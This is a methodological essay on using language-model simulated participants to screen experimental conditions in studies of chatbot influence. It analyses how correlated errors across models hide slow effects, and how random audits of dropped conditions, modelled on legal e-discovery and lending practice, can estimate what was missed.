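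Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately warm chatbots produced more attachment than the warmest ones. Teams often save money by testing the most extreme version of a treatment first, assuming that if it has no effect, milder versions won't either. Here, testing only the warmest chatbots would have understated the effect on attachment, even with human participants.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chatbot mode (text or voice) and conversation type, and had them use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. For the same amount of daily use, people with a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavy use. The baseline for dependence was measured after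 the first week, so a one-session simulation would have ended before it.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, but it has the same weakness because it followed users over time without assigning them to conditions. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

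*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, so a simulator that showed no effect on loneliness might have been right. Chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game players after one week and after two, so some slow effects that screening could hide may be benign.

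A team could try to simulate all four weeks by giving each simulated user a memory of earlier sessions, but this may not work. The simulated users in PRISM-X did not respond to a chatbot's warmth even from one message to the next, and in Teo's public-goods simulations, contributions did not fall over ten rounds as they do among people. The team might do better to describe the trial to a model and ask it to predict the result. GPT-4 has predicted the results of some experiments well, but it has been tested mostly on short surveys.

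Screening can also save teams the most money when effects are slow to appear. Kirk and colleagues' longer trial scheduled 21 sessions for each of 2,028 people, or more than 42,000 in total. Few teams could afford that for more than a handful of conditions, so a condition that shows no effect in simulation is especially likely never to be tested on people.

### Has anyone tested the dropped conditions?

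None of these studies screened a set of AI-influence conditions on simulated participants and then tested the rejected ones on people. The closest substitutes are comparisons like PRISM-X, which have both a simulated and a human result for every condition. But PRISM-X's four chatbots are too few to estimate sensitivity, and they weren't chosen to represent the many designs a screening team would try.

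Researchers are already building screening tools without that evidence. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) test chatbots that explain to hospital patients how to look after themselves at home, and describe the test as a screening step before human evaluation. Each of eight models taught simulated patients based on 320 real cases, and the patients then answered questions about their care. They scored 0.72 out of 1 with the best model and 0.42 with the worst.

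Jang and colleagues had two emergency physicians talk to 48 of the simulated patients and judge whether they matched their assigned personality, education and medical history. No real patients took part in the teaching, and Jang and colleagues state that the scores don't measure real learning. A simulated patient can sound convincingly anxious without misunderstanding what a real anxious patient would.

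### Are people more or less susceptible than their simulations?

False negatives would be easy to deal with if simulated participants were biased consistently in either direction. They might always be at least as susceptible as people, which sounds plausible because they give in to mere repetition. In that case, the real effect could never be larger than the simulated one, and a team could safely drop any condition with a simulated effect near zero. If they were always less susceptible by some fixed factor, the team could lower its threshold for keeping a condition by the same factor and again miss nothing.

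Neither pattern holds, even within one simulator. In Moore and colleagues' study, GPT-5 raised the belief that felons should regain the right to vote from 0.01 to 0.93 in the target with the added description of beliefs. When the same target started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the other side, its belief didn't change. A team screening arguments on this topic would have kept those for voting rights and dropped those against, with no human evidence that either set works better.

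In Wang and Hu's data, the simulated effects aren't a constant multiple of the human effects either. Qwen 72B showed 72 percent of the human effect of confident wording on mathematics questions, 2 percent on law questions, and nearly eight times the human difference between the two subjects. Keeping the confident wording on law questions would require a threshold under 2 percentage points, which almost every condition would pass.

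## What happens when different simulators miss the same effects?

To catch effects that one company's model misses, a team could also screen its conditions on another company's model and pass any condition that shows an effect on either. This helps less the more often the two models miss the same effects.

### What a second simulator recovers

Suppose each simulator misses a share β of the real effects. Let φ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing that one simulator missed an effect doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Then

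share that both miss = β² + φβ(1 − β)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables that each have variance β(1 − β). With β = 0.3, two simulators both miss 9 percent of real effects if their errors are independent, and 21.6 percent if φ = 0.6. The second simulator therefore detects 70 percent of the real effects that the first one misses if their errors are independent, but only 28 percent if φ = 0.6.

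The share of real effects lost also depends on the rule for combining the simulators' results. A cautious team might pass only the conditions on which both simulators show an effect, but at φ = 0.6 this rule would lose 38 percent of real effects, more than using one simulator would. Passing a condition if either simulator shows an effect would lose fewer real effects but let through more false positives.

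Following a majority vote can give very different results from accepting an answer that any one model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers given by only one model were probably lucky guesses.

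*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) has a formula that extends the calculation to any number of simulators. Each model *j* gets a hidden score for each question,

*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) *ξ*ⱼ

where *U* is common to all models, *ξ*ⱼ is specific to one, and the model makes an error when its score crosses a threshold. The table applies this to simulators that each miss 30 percent of effects. In the right-hand column, ρ is about 0.82, which makes the misses of any two simulators correlate at 0.6.

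| Number of simulators | All miss, independent errors | All miss, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.5% |

Ten simulators with correlated errors therefore miss slightly more effects than two with independent errors. They may miss even more than the formula predicts, because it assumes that effects range smoothly from easy to hard to detect. Suppose every simulator misses the same 20.5 percent of effects, and each also misses a random 12 percent of the rest. Any two simulators would still have β = 0.3 and φ = 0.6, but ten together would miss 20.5 percent of effects.

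### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

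Using more capable models may increase the overlap in the effects that simulators miss. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. After adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

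Those two studies measured whether models give the same answer, whereas φ depends only on whether both are wrong. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured shared errors directly for 17 models that answer questions about images, and found a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. If the two simulators in the example had a correlation of 0.53, 20 percent of real effects would be missed by both.

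Numerical estimates show a similar overlap. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that nobody could simply look up. Errors correlated at 0.91 between answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. They convert such correlations into a number of independent answers:

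effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. Thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent ones. At the correlation between different models, thirty answers would be worth about 1.65.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. That figure probably overstates the overlap, because Spiro measures the errors against yes-or-no outcomes. If three forecasters each sensibly give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three have an error of 0.7, even if they reached their forecasts independently.

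Kim and colleagues' second task is more like screening. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and their errors were measured against human ratings. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation arises because an unusual human rating would add the same error to every model. Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants received no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

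If we compare experimental conditions to the applicants and laboratories to the firms, 20 laboratories could screen the same conditions separately and all drop the same fifth of them. The 20 percent isn't a false negative rate, because some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, just as some dropped conditions have no effect.

The strongest models may miss fewer effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six recent models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a median error of 0.053 SD. The five newest models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had nearly equal mean squared errors (0.021 to 0.024 on the same 21 papers), and a few badly predicted papers accounted for much of the error. This suggests that the models were wrong about the same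 papers, but Vivalt doesn't report the correlation between their errors. Repeated forecasts from the same model correlated at 0.97 on average, so asking one model twice is no substitute for using a second simulator.

### The waiting-time experiment

None of these studies measured φ for the treatment effects that simulated participants miss. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* comes closer, because it includes an experiment that none of its 11 models fully reproduced.

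In this experiment, four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and the wait for delivery depends on how many earlier consumers bought it. In one condition, nobody knows how good the product is. In the other, each consumer has a 50 percent chance of knowing, so a longer wait suggests quality to those who don't know. They become less likely to buy when the wait is short and more likely to buy when it is longer.

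Four of the models showed neither effect. Three GPT models showed only the short-wait effect. GPT-4's purchase rate at a one-week wait fell from 100 to 12 percent when other consumers might be informed. Four other models showed only the long-wait effect. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's purchase rate rose from 1 to 51 percent at a three-week wait, but at one week it was near 100 percent in both conditions.

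A team that screened with both GPT-4 and this version of Qwen, and kept any effect that either model showed, would have kept both effects. Adding the two other GPT models to GPT-4 would not have recovered any effect that GPT-4 missed. This is a good reason to choose simulators from different families, although the evidence comes from only two effects and from models that are now old.

### How a whole kind of effect disappears

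In the earlier example, a team screened 200 conditions and confirmed 28 effects. Suppose that 40 of the conditions really have effects. 150 conditions aim to change people within one conversation, and 30 of them work. The other 50 aim to change people over weeks of use, and 10 of them work. Suppose also that the human tests last long enough to detect the slow effects.

| | One conversation | Weeks of use | All |
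|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Real effects | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Real effects missed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Real effects confirmed | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 20% | 70% |
| Screened-out conditions | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| False omission rate | 4% | 20% | 9% |

Slow effects make up 25 percent of the real effects but only 7 percent of the confirmed ones, even though the overall sensitivity of 70 percent looks tolerable. Anyone who read only the confirmed results would conclude that chatbots influence people almost entirely within single conversations.

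A second simulator with the same weakness would barely change this conclusion. Suppose it has the same sensitivity to each kind of effect as the first, and errs independently of it within each kind. Together, the two would miss an average of 0.5 fast effects and 6.4 slow ones. Slow effects would rise only from 7 to 11 percent of the confirmed total.

Across all 40 effects, the two simulators' misses would correlate at about 0.40, only because both tend to miss slow effects. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that shared difficulty also explained most of the overlap in errors when language models had to infer what their teammates were thinking. That shared difficulty was enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as independence would predict. Assuming independence among the slow effects also overstates how much the second simulator helps. If both simulators run only one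 session, neither can show what would happen in later weeks.

### What a simulated null is worth

A simulated null (a result showing no effect, or too small an effect to pass) is evidence against a real effect only if the simulator would probably have shown one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an effect after a null = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

With an overall sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, a null result multiplies the odds that a condition has an effect by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Those odds start at 1 to 4, because 40 of the 200 conditions have effects. After a null result they fall to about 1 to 11, a probability of 9 percent.

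For slow effects, sensitivity is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so a null result leaves the probability of an effect at 20 percent. For effects that arise in one conversation, the multiplier is 0.17, and a null result lowers the probability to 4 percent. A team that knew only its simulator's overall sensitivity would assign a 9 percent probability of an effect to every dropped condition, less than half the correct figure for slow effects.

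A second null result from a similar model is weaker evidence than the first. If the two simulators' errors were independent, the second null would multiply the odds that the effect is real by another 0.375. If their results correlate at 0.6, both for real effects and for conditions that do nothing, it multiplies those odds by only 0.72/0.92 = 0.78. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat null results from ten laboratories' simulations like null results from ten experiments on people.

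### When the survivors shape the next round

The loss can grow if the team uses its confirmed results to improve the simulator. Suppose it retrains the simulator on the outcomes of all 200 conditions and records the dropped ones as having no effect. In these data, only 2 of the 50 slow conditions appear to work, or 4 percent instead of the true 20 percent. The error is much smaller for the fast conditions, where 26 of 150 appear to work, or 17 percent. The new simulator would therefore be trained to treat slow effects as rare because the old one missed most of them.

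Leaving out the dropped conditions avoids these false labels. But the training data then include only two slow effects, both of which the old simulator could already show.

Confirmed results also influence what researchers try next. Suppose the team proposes another 200 conditions and divides them in proportion to its confirmed effects, into 186 fast and 14 slow. If a fifth of each still work and the simulator hasn't changed, the team can expect to confirm about 32 fast effects and 0.6 slow ones. By the same rule, the third round would include only three or four slow conditions.

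Overall sensitivity would rise from 70 percent to 82 percent in the second round and 86 percent in the third. The share of passed conditions that human tests confirm would also rise, from 47 percent to 51 percent and then 52 percent. The simulator would appear to be improving only because the team had stopped proposing the conditions it handles badly.

This calculation is hypothetical, and no team would follow the rule so mechanically, but theories could have a similar influence. A theory based on the 28 confirmed effects would mostly concern tone, wording and argument, because these can change people within one conversation. Researchers would then use the theory to design more conditions of that kind. The missing slow conditions would no longer count as false negatives, because nobody would have proposed them.

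Messeri and Crockett call mistaking such a narrowed search for a complete one the "illusion of exploratory breadth". A team that tests 60 of 200 conditions on people, without simulation, knows that the other 140 are untested. After screening, the team has a simulated result for each of those 140, so they look tested. The results for the 40 slow conditions carry no information, so the team has explored 160 conditions but believes it has explored 200.

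Researchers have always explored narrowly, following fashion, funding and their laboratory's strengths, but these habits vary between laboratories. Screening on similar simulators would narrow every laboratory's exploration in the same way, although exploring 160 conditions would still be far better than exploring 60.

### Would human data, different models or human nominations help?

Training simulators on human data can help with familiar kinds of treatment. When Kolluri and colleagues trained their Socrates models on some of a study's conditions, the match with human answers in its other conditions improved by 71 percent. For new studies, the better of the two models improved on its untrained version by 26 percent. A team that has tested several versions of a chatbot on people might therefore get a much better simulator for further versions by training it on those results.

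These figures measure how closely the simulated answers match the spread of human answers, and Li and Ji found that a closer match doesn't reliably make the estimated effects more accurate. A more basic problem is that the 210 experiments behind Socrates come from a program of survey experiments, so a model can't learn much from them about habits that form over weeks. If many laboratories trained their simulators on the same public dataset, the simulators would share its gaps.

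The evidence is mixed on whether simulators with different structures make different errors. Suh, Moon and Chang (2025), in *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, built a network that links people to the survey answers they chose. It fills in missing answers without using any text, and it was as accurate as the best language model they trained for the task. Yet both methods were wrong on 39.6 percent of the answers, and exactly one was wrong on 7 percent. These figures give a correlation between their errors (φ) of about 0.86.

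Some of the shared misses must be answers that no method could have predicted from the available facts about a person. On new questions, φ fell to about 0.59, even though the network then had to use a language model's representation of the text. Suh and colleagues predicted individual answers rather than treatment effects, so these values may not apply to screening. They do show that two very different programs can make much the same mistakes when they are trained on the same data. Goel and colleagues likewise suspect that changing a language model's architecture may not be enough to make its errors different.

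A simulator with a different structure is more likely to help when it supplies something that ordinary simulators lack. In Moore and colleagues' study, for example, bare repetition swayed the simulated person with explicitly linked beliefs much less easily than the ordinary one. A team could similarly build a simulated user whose habits strengthen with each session, but without human data on slow effects, the team would have to guess how quickly they strengthen.

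People can also nominate conditions directly. A therapist or teacher who has watched somebody become dependent on a chatbot over several months can propose a condition that a simulator would rank near the bottom. This is probably the best of the three remedies for slow effects, because it draws on experience that a one-session simulation leaves out.

Human judgment isn't fully independent of the models, however. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors in human and language-model predictions were positively correlated in forecasting and social science data. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Spiro suggests that models inherited some human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' average errors across five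 topics correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors, though five topics is a very small sample.

The overlap in missed effects could grow if people consult language models before nominating conditions. Spiro looked for such an influence among forecasters on the website Metaculus and found no clear sign that ChatGPT's release had shifted their predictions toward the models' biases. But the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and these forecasters are unusually skilled.

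The people making nominations don't have to forecast better than the simulator. In the 200-condition example, a dropped slow condition has a one in five chance of working, compared with one in 25 for a dropped fast condition. Someone who recognized only that the simulator couldn't represent weeks of use, and picked at random from the dropped slow conditions, would find missed effects five times as often as someone picking at random from the dropped fast ones.

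## How does a random audit of screened-out conditions measure what was missed?

To estimate how many effects it has missed, a team has to test a random sample of the screened-out conditions on people. The share of the sample with real effects is an unbiased estimate of the false omission rate, which is the share of all screened-out conditions that have real effects. Therapists and teachers can nominate conditions that a simulator undervalues, but the team can't estimate the rate from their nominations, because they choose conditions they already suspect the simulator got wrong.

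### The procedure

In the example of 200 conditions, the team passes 60 and drops 140. To audit the dropped ones, it would:

1. List all 200 conditions before the screening, and save the simulated effect of each one together with the model version, prompts and personas that produced it.
2. Before collecting any human data, write down how many dropped conditions it will audit, how it will draw them, which outcomes it will measure, how large an effect must be to count, and what result would make it change the screening.
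3. Draw 30 of the 140 dropped conditions with a random number generator, which gives each one a probability of 30/140, or 21 percent.
4. Test those 30 in the same human experiment as the 60 passed conditions, with the same control group, recruitment, outcomes and number of people per group.
5. Estimate the false omission rate from the 30 results, and then the sensitivity.

The second step prevents the team from stopping just because one sample looks good. Lawyers run similar audits on documents that a software search has set aside. Some draw a sample, stop if it contains nothing relevant, and otherwise resume the search and draw again. According to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), this makes a search look better than it is, because the process tends to stop on a sample that missed relevant documents by chance. Suppose that 14 of the 140 dropped conditions have real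 effects and a team audits 10 at a time. Each sample has about a one in three chance of containing none of the 14. A team that keeps drawing until it gets a clean sample has about a 70 percent chance of getting one within three tries, even if it improves nothing between tries.

In the fourth step, the analysts shouldn't know which conditions passed the screen. Every experiment involves small decisions, such as which inattentive participants to exclude, and an analyst who expects the dropped conditions to do nothing may make those decisions differently. In an antitrust case about broiler chickens, *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) similarly required a lawyer who knew the case to judge a mixed sample of accepted and rejected documents without seeing how anyone had classified them before.

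### From three effects to an estimate of sensitivity

Suppose the audit turns up effects in 3 of the 30 conditions, and assume for now that the human tests make no errors. Then

false omission rate ≈ 3/30 = 10%

missed effects ≈ 10% × 140 = 14

sensitivity ≈ 28 / (28 + 14) = 67%

The same estimate comes from weighting each tested condition by the inverse of its probability of being tested. The 60 passed conditions were certain to be tested, so each counts once. An audited condition had a probability of 30/140, so it counts 140/30 = 4.67 times, once for itself and 3.67 times for dropped conditions that the team didn't draw. In general,

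estimated number of real effects = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if tested condition *i* has an effect and 0 if it doesn't, and *π*ᵢ is its probability of being tested. Here the sum is 28 × 1 + 3 × 4.67 = 42. The formula also works if the team gives some dropped conditions a higher probability than others, as long as it knows every probability and none is zero.

The correction that Begg and Greenes published for medical tests is the same calculation written in terms of rates:

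sensitivity = *a* × *c* / [*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *f*]

where *a* is the share of conditions that pass (30 percent), *c* the share of passed conditions with real effects (47 percent) and *f* the false omission rate (10 percent). It assumes that, among conditions with the same screening result, those tested on people are no more or less likely to work than the rest. Doctors often can't be sure of this, because a patient with a normal scan may get a biopsy on account of other symptoms. A random draw guarantees it, apart from the luck of the draw.

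If the team had picked the 30 conditions by hand and found the same three effects, it would know only that between 3 and 113 of the dropped conditions work, since the other 110 could all work or all fail. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates similarly cautious bounds for models that predict whether borrowers will repay, where the outcomes of some loans are hidden. Revealing about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes at random removed only 16 percent of the ambiguity about a model's largest errors, while choosing the most informative outcomes removed 61 percent. But these bounds don't use the revealed outcomes to estimate the others. Most of a random sample's value comes from allowing a team to make that estimate.

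### How precise is an audit of 30?

Three effects are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 3 out of 30 is 2.1 to 26.5 percent. An audit of this size would have only a 2.5 percent chance of finding three or more effects if the true rate were 2.1 percent, and the same chance of finding three or fewer if it were 26.5 percent. The number of missed effects could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 37, and sensitivity could be from 90 down to 43 percent.

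This interval treats the 140 dropped conditions as an infinite population. Correcting for the team having tested more than a fifth of them narrows the range slightly, to between 4 and 34 missed effects. The table uses the simpler calculation without this correction, and gives a one-sided bound when an audit finds no missed effects.

| Effects found in 30 audited conditions | Estimated missed effects among 140 | 95% range | Estimated sensitivity | 95% range |
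|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 13 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 to 24 | 86% | 54% to 97% |
| 3 | 14 | 3 to 37 | 67% | 43% to 90% |
| 6 | 28 | 11 to 54 | 50% | 34% to 72% |

An audit of this size can't distinguish a sensitivity of 60 percent from one of 75 percent, but it can show whether the simulator is roughly as good as the team hoped or misses half of the real effects. Without the audit, the team would know only that sensitivity was between 17 and 100 percent.

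The first row is the easiest to misread. Finding no effects in 30 conditions doesn't mean that there are none among the 140. If the true false omission rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound for a sample of *n* is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 10 percent for 30 conditions and 5 percent for 60. Even if an audit of 30 conditions finds no effects, the team could have missed 13, almost a third of the real effects in the example.

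### When the human tests make mistakes

With about 390 people per group, the human tests have a false alarm rate of 5 percent (the share of ineffective conditions that seem to work) and a power of 80 percent (the chance of detecting a real effect of 0.2 SD). The share of audited conditions that appear to work is then

observed rate = power × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, solve this equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

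true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (power − false alarm rate)

For the audit, this is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7 percent, so the best estimate is about 9 missed effects rather than 14.

The same errors affect the passed conditions, so the team has to correct those results too. An observed rate of 28 out of 60 corresponds to a true rate of 56 percent, or about 33 real effects. The corrected sensitivity is 33 / (33 + 9), or 78 percent, up from 67 percent. The estimate rises because the human tests produced more misses than false alarms among the passed conditions, and more false alarms than misses among the dropped ones.

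The correction also suggests that nearly half of the apparent audit effects are spurious. At a true rate of 6.7 percent, 2 of the 30 audited conditions work. On average, the tests would detect 1.6 of these and produce 1.4 false alarms among the other 28. By the same calculation, only about 1 of the 28 effects confirmed among the passed conditions is a false alarm. If none of the 140 dropped conditions worked, an audit of 30 would still show three or more effects 19 percent of the time.

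A team should therefore repeat the test on fresh participants before reporting that its simulator missed any effects. Three conditions are few enough to retest with 650 people per group, which gives a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. A false alarm has a 5 percent chance of appearing again. If two of the three effects replicate, the correction must use the combined power of both tests (76 percent) and their combined false alarm rate (0.25 percent). The estimated false omission rate is then about 8.5 percent, or 12 missed effects. If none replicates, the upper bound is 17 missed effects instead of 13, because the two tests together miss about a quarter of real effects.

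### How far to trust the correction

The correction can produce an impossible rate. A single apparent effect among 30 conditions gives (0.033 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about −2 percent. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain that the Rogan-Gladen formula often produces impossible rates. Here the negative rate means only that the audit found fewer apparent effects than false alarms alone would produce on average. The team should report an estimate of zero and the upper bound.

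Izbicki and colleagues also object that the formula treats the test's accuracy as known. Edwards and colleagues' own example shows how much this can matter. Among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

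A screening team chooses the false alarm rate when it sets the significance level, but power is harder to know because it depends on the size of the effects. The effects a simulator misses may well be smaller than those it detects, and if so, the human tests will miss more of them too. If power were 50 percent among the dropped conditions and 80 percent among the passed ones, the corrected false omission rate would be 11 percent and the sensitivity 68 percent, close to the values the calculation started with. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) handles a similar problem in industrial machine inspection by correcting each pool of recordings separately, using a range of plausible false alarm rates. A screening team could do the same with a range of values for power.

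According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed for the corrected rate performs poorly, and researchers often apply the correction to the ends of an exact interval instead. If the audit finds 3 effects in 30 conditions, the second method gives an interval of 0 to 29 percent for the false omission rate. That interval includes zero, so before any replication the team can't rule out that it missed nothing.

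### A small test gives false reassurance

Testing the audited conditions on fewer people than the passed ones saves money but makes the audit more likely to miss real effects. With 50 people per group, the whole audit would need 1,500 people instead of 11,700, but each test would have only about a 17 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. If three of the 30 conditions really have effects of that size, there is a 57 percent chance that the team will detect none of them. After retesting and discarding any false alarms, the team will then probably report that the screening missed nothing.

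The correction doesn't make an audit with such low power reliable. It divides by power minus the false alarm rate, which is only 0.12 here, so one additional apparent effect raises the estimated false omission rate by 28 percentage points. With 80 percent power, one more would add about 4 points.

Even a full-sized audit is informative only about effects large enough for it to detect. With 390 people per group, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD is 29 percent. A team whose audit finds no effects can therefore conclude that the screen probably missed few effects of 0.2 SD or more, but not how many smaller ones it missed.

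### Sampling the documents nobody read

Lawyers have a lot of experience with these audits. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it has, and there may be millions to search. A keyword search or a trained program selects some, and nobody reads the rest. Lawyers call the unselected documents the "null set" and the share of them that is relevant "elusion", which is the false omission rate. They call sensitivity "recall".

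The documents a search retrieves can mislead people about how much it missed. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), two defense lawyers used IBM's search software on about 40,000 documents from a real case. They kept refining each search until they believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then mixed in random samples of documents that the searches hadn't retrieved, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. On average, the searches had found about 20 percent of the relevant documents. The lawyers' confidence is easy to understand, since 79 percent of the documents they had seen were relevant.

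The 20 percent figure is an upper limit on recall. Relevant documents made up less than 2 percent of the database for most searches, so a sample from the whole database would have contained very few. Blair and Maron instead sampled only from parts they expected to be rich in relevant documents, so they could count some of the documents the lawyers had missed but not estimate the total.

In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a random sample over a party's objections in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*. The city of Rockford, Illinois, had sued the drug company Mallinckrodt over the price of the medicine Acthar, and both sides had agreed to use keyword searches to find relevant documents. The plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents the searches did not return. Mallinckrodt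 proposed to look for missing documents only if the other side had reason to believe that particular categories were missing. The court reasoned that some relevant documents would certainly be missed and that a sample could estimate how many. It also observed that parties may prefer not to know, because a bad answer can lead to more expense. A research team that has already published its confirmed effects has much the same incentive not to audit the conditions it screened out.

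The Rockford sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of 2 points at 95 percent confidence, which takes at most about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the profession's "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. A few lawyers can read that many documents, but testing that many conditions would take more than 900,000 people, so audits of experimental conditions will be much less precise.

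### A low miss rate can hide a large loss

Another lawsuit, over hip implants made by Biomet, shows how a true number from an audit can mislead. Keyword searches had reduced 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. A random sample of the rest indicated that between 0.55 and 1.33 percent were relevant. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to start again with a better method. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana (2013), in its *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, refused, because the sample suggested that a new search would find a "comparatively modest number" of documents at a cost of a million dollars or more.

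But among 15.6 million documents, a rate of about 1 percent meant that the keywords had missed between 86,000 and 210,000 relevant ones, by the law firm Morgan Lewis's (2013) calculation. They had retrieved between 180,000 and 230,000, so sensitivity was between 46 and 73 percent. The court may still have been right about the cost, but it should have weighed that cost against a loss of perhaps a third or half of the relevant documents. A team that reports only the false omission rate of its screening makes it easy to overlook a similar loss.

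Gilbert's order in the chicken case avoids this problem by requiring an estimate of recall. A party that uses software to select documents must randomly sample 500 documents it judged relevant, 500 that a reviewer rejected, and 2,000 that nobody read. An expert judges all 3,000 blind, and the party scales the results from each sample up to the full size of its group. The accepted documents have to be checked because some are irrelevant and would otherwise inflate the estimate. ACEDS, in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, likewise warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall. For experimental conditions, testing the selected conditions on human participants already provides this check.

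Under the order, recall of 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate search but is not a pass mark. What was missed also matters. If the sample suggests that many important, non-duplicate documents remain, the search continues and the audit is repeated. The same rule would be sensible for screening, because missing three variations on a tone of voice that already passed is a smaller loss than missing one effect of a kind that nobody has confirmed.

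### Lending to people the model rejects

Lending is a closer analogy, since a lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only by making the loan. Some lenders have therefore lent at random to people they would normally turn down. The online lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications this way in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 percent of these loans went bad, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo had approved normally.

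The random loans also showed that Monedo would have overestimated its scoring model's accuracy by about 0.12 if it had checked the model only on accepted applicants. The real accuracy was about 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 without using the random loans, by filling in the rejected applicants' outcomes with guesses based on earlier scores, but they needed the random loans to confirm that the guesses worked. A screening team that filled in missing results with simulated effects would need a random audit for the same reason, because a simulator with a blind spot would supply bad guesses exactly where the team needed good ones.

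In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) tested directly for false negatives at a South African lender whose managers suspected that its loan officers were too strict. The officers sorted rejected applicants into 787 marginal cases and 705 hopeless ones. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal cases for approval, with a probability of 50 percent for applicants with better credit scores and 25 percent for the others. The officers made 172 additional loans, and 71.5 percent of these borrowers repaid in full, not far below the 76.4 percent of normally approved first-time borrowers. The additional loans appear to have been profitable, so the managers were probably right.

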